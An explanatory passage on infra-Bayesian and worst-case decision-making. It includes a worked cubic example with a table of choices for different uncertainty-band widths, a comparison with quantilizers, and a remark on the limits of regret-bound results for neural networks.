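All these methods start from hypotheses that describe the relevant outcomes exactly, apart from noise. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified because it is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The agent values an action by its lowest expected utility over the set. A hypothesis is true if its set contains the true distribution, so an agent that is smaller than its world could hold a true hypothesis about part of it.

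In the cubic example, the analyst assumes that the true value lies within 0.02 of the line 0.97x for x up to 1, and within kx³ of it beyond that, rather than exactly on the line. Each curve in this band, together with the noise, gives one distribution of observations. The analyst then picks the x between 0 and 5 whose worst case across the band is best.

| k | Chosen x | Worst case at that x | True value |
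|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 3.60 | −1.25 |
| 0.06 | 2.32 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With k = 0.06, the analyst comes close to the true maximum of 1.72 without knowing the form of the missing term. A band that is too narrow excludes the truth and leads to the same bad choice as the line, while one that is too wide is safe but gives up much of the possible gain. Data between −1 and 1 cannot determine k, so the analyst has to justify the choice of k on other grounds.

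The quantilizer follows similar reasoning, since it has the best guarantee against every hidden cost whose average under the base distribution stays below a given bound. In infra-Bayesianism, the agent can also learn from experience which of several sets is right. Appel and Kosoy derived bounds on the regret of such learners in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). These results relax the assumption of realizability, but they are theorems about idealized learners. They give no method for choosing the sets for a large neural network or for computing the worst case over them.
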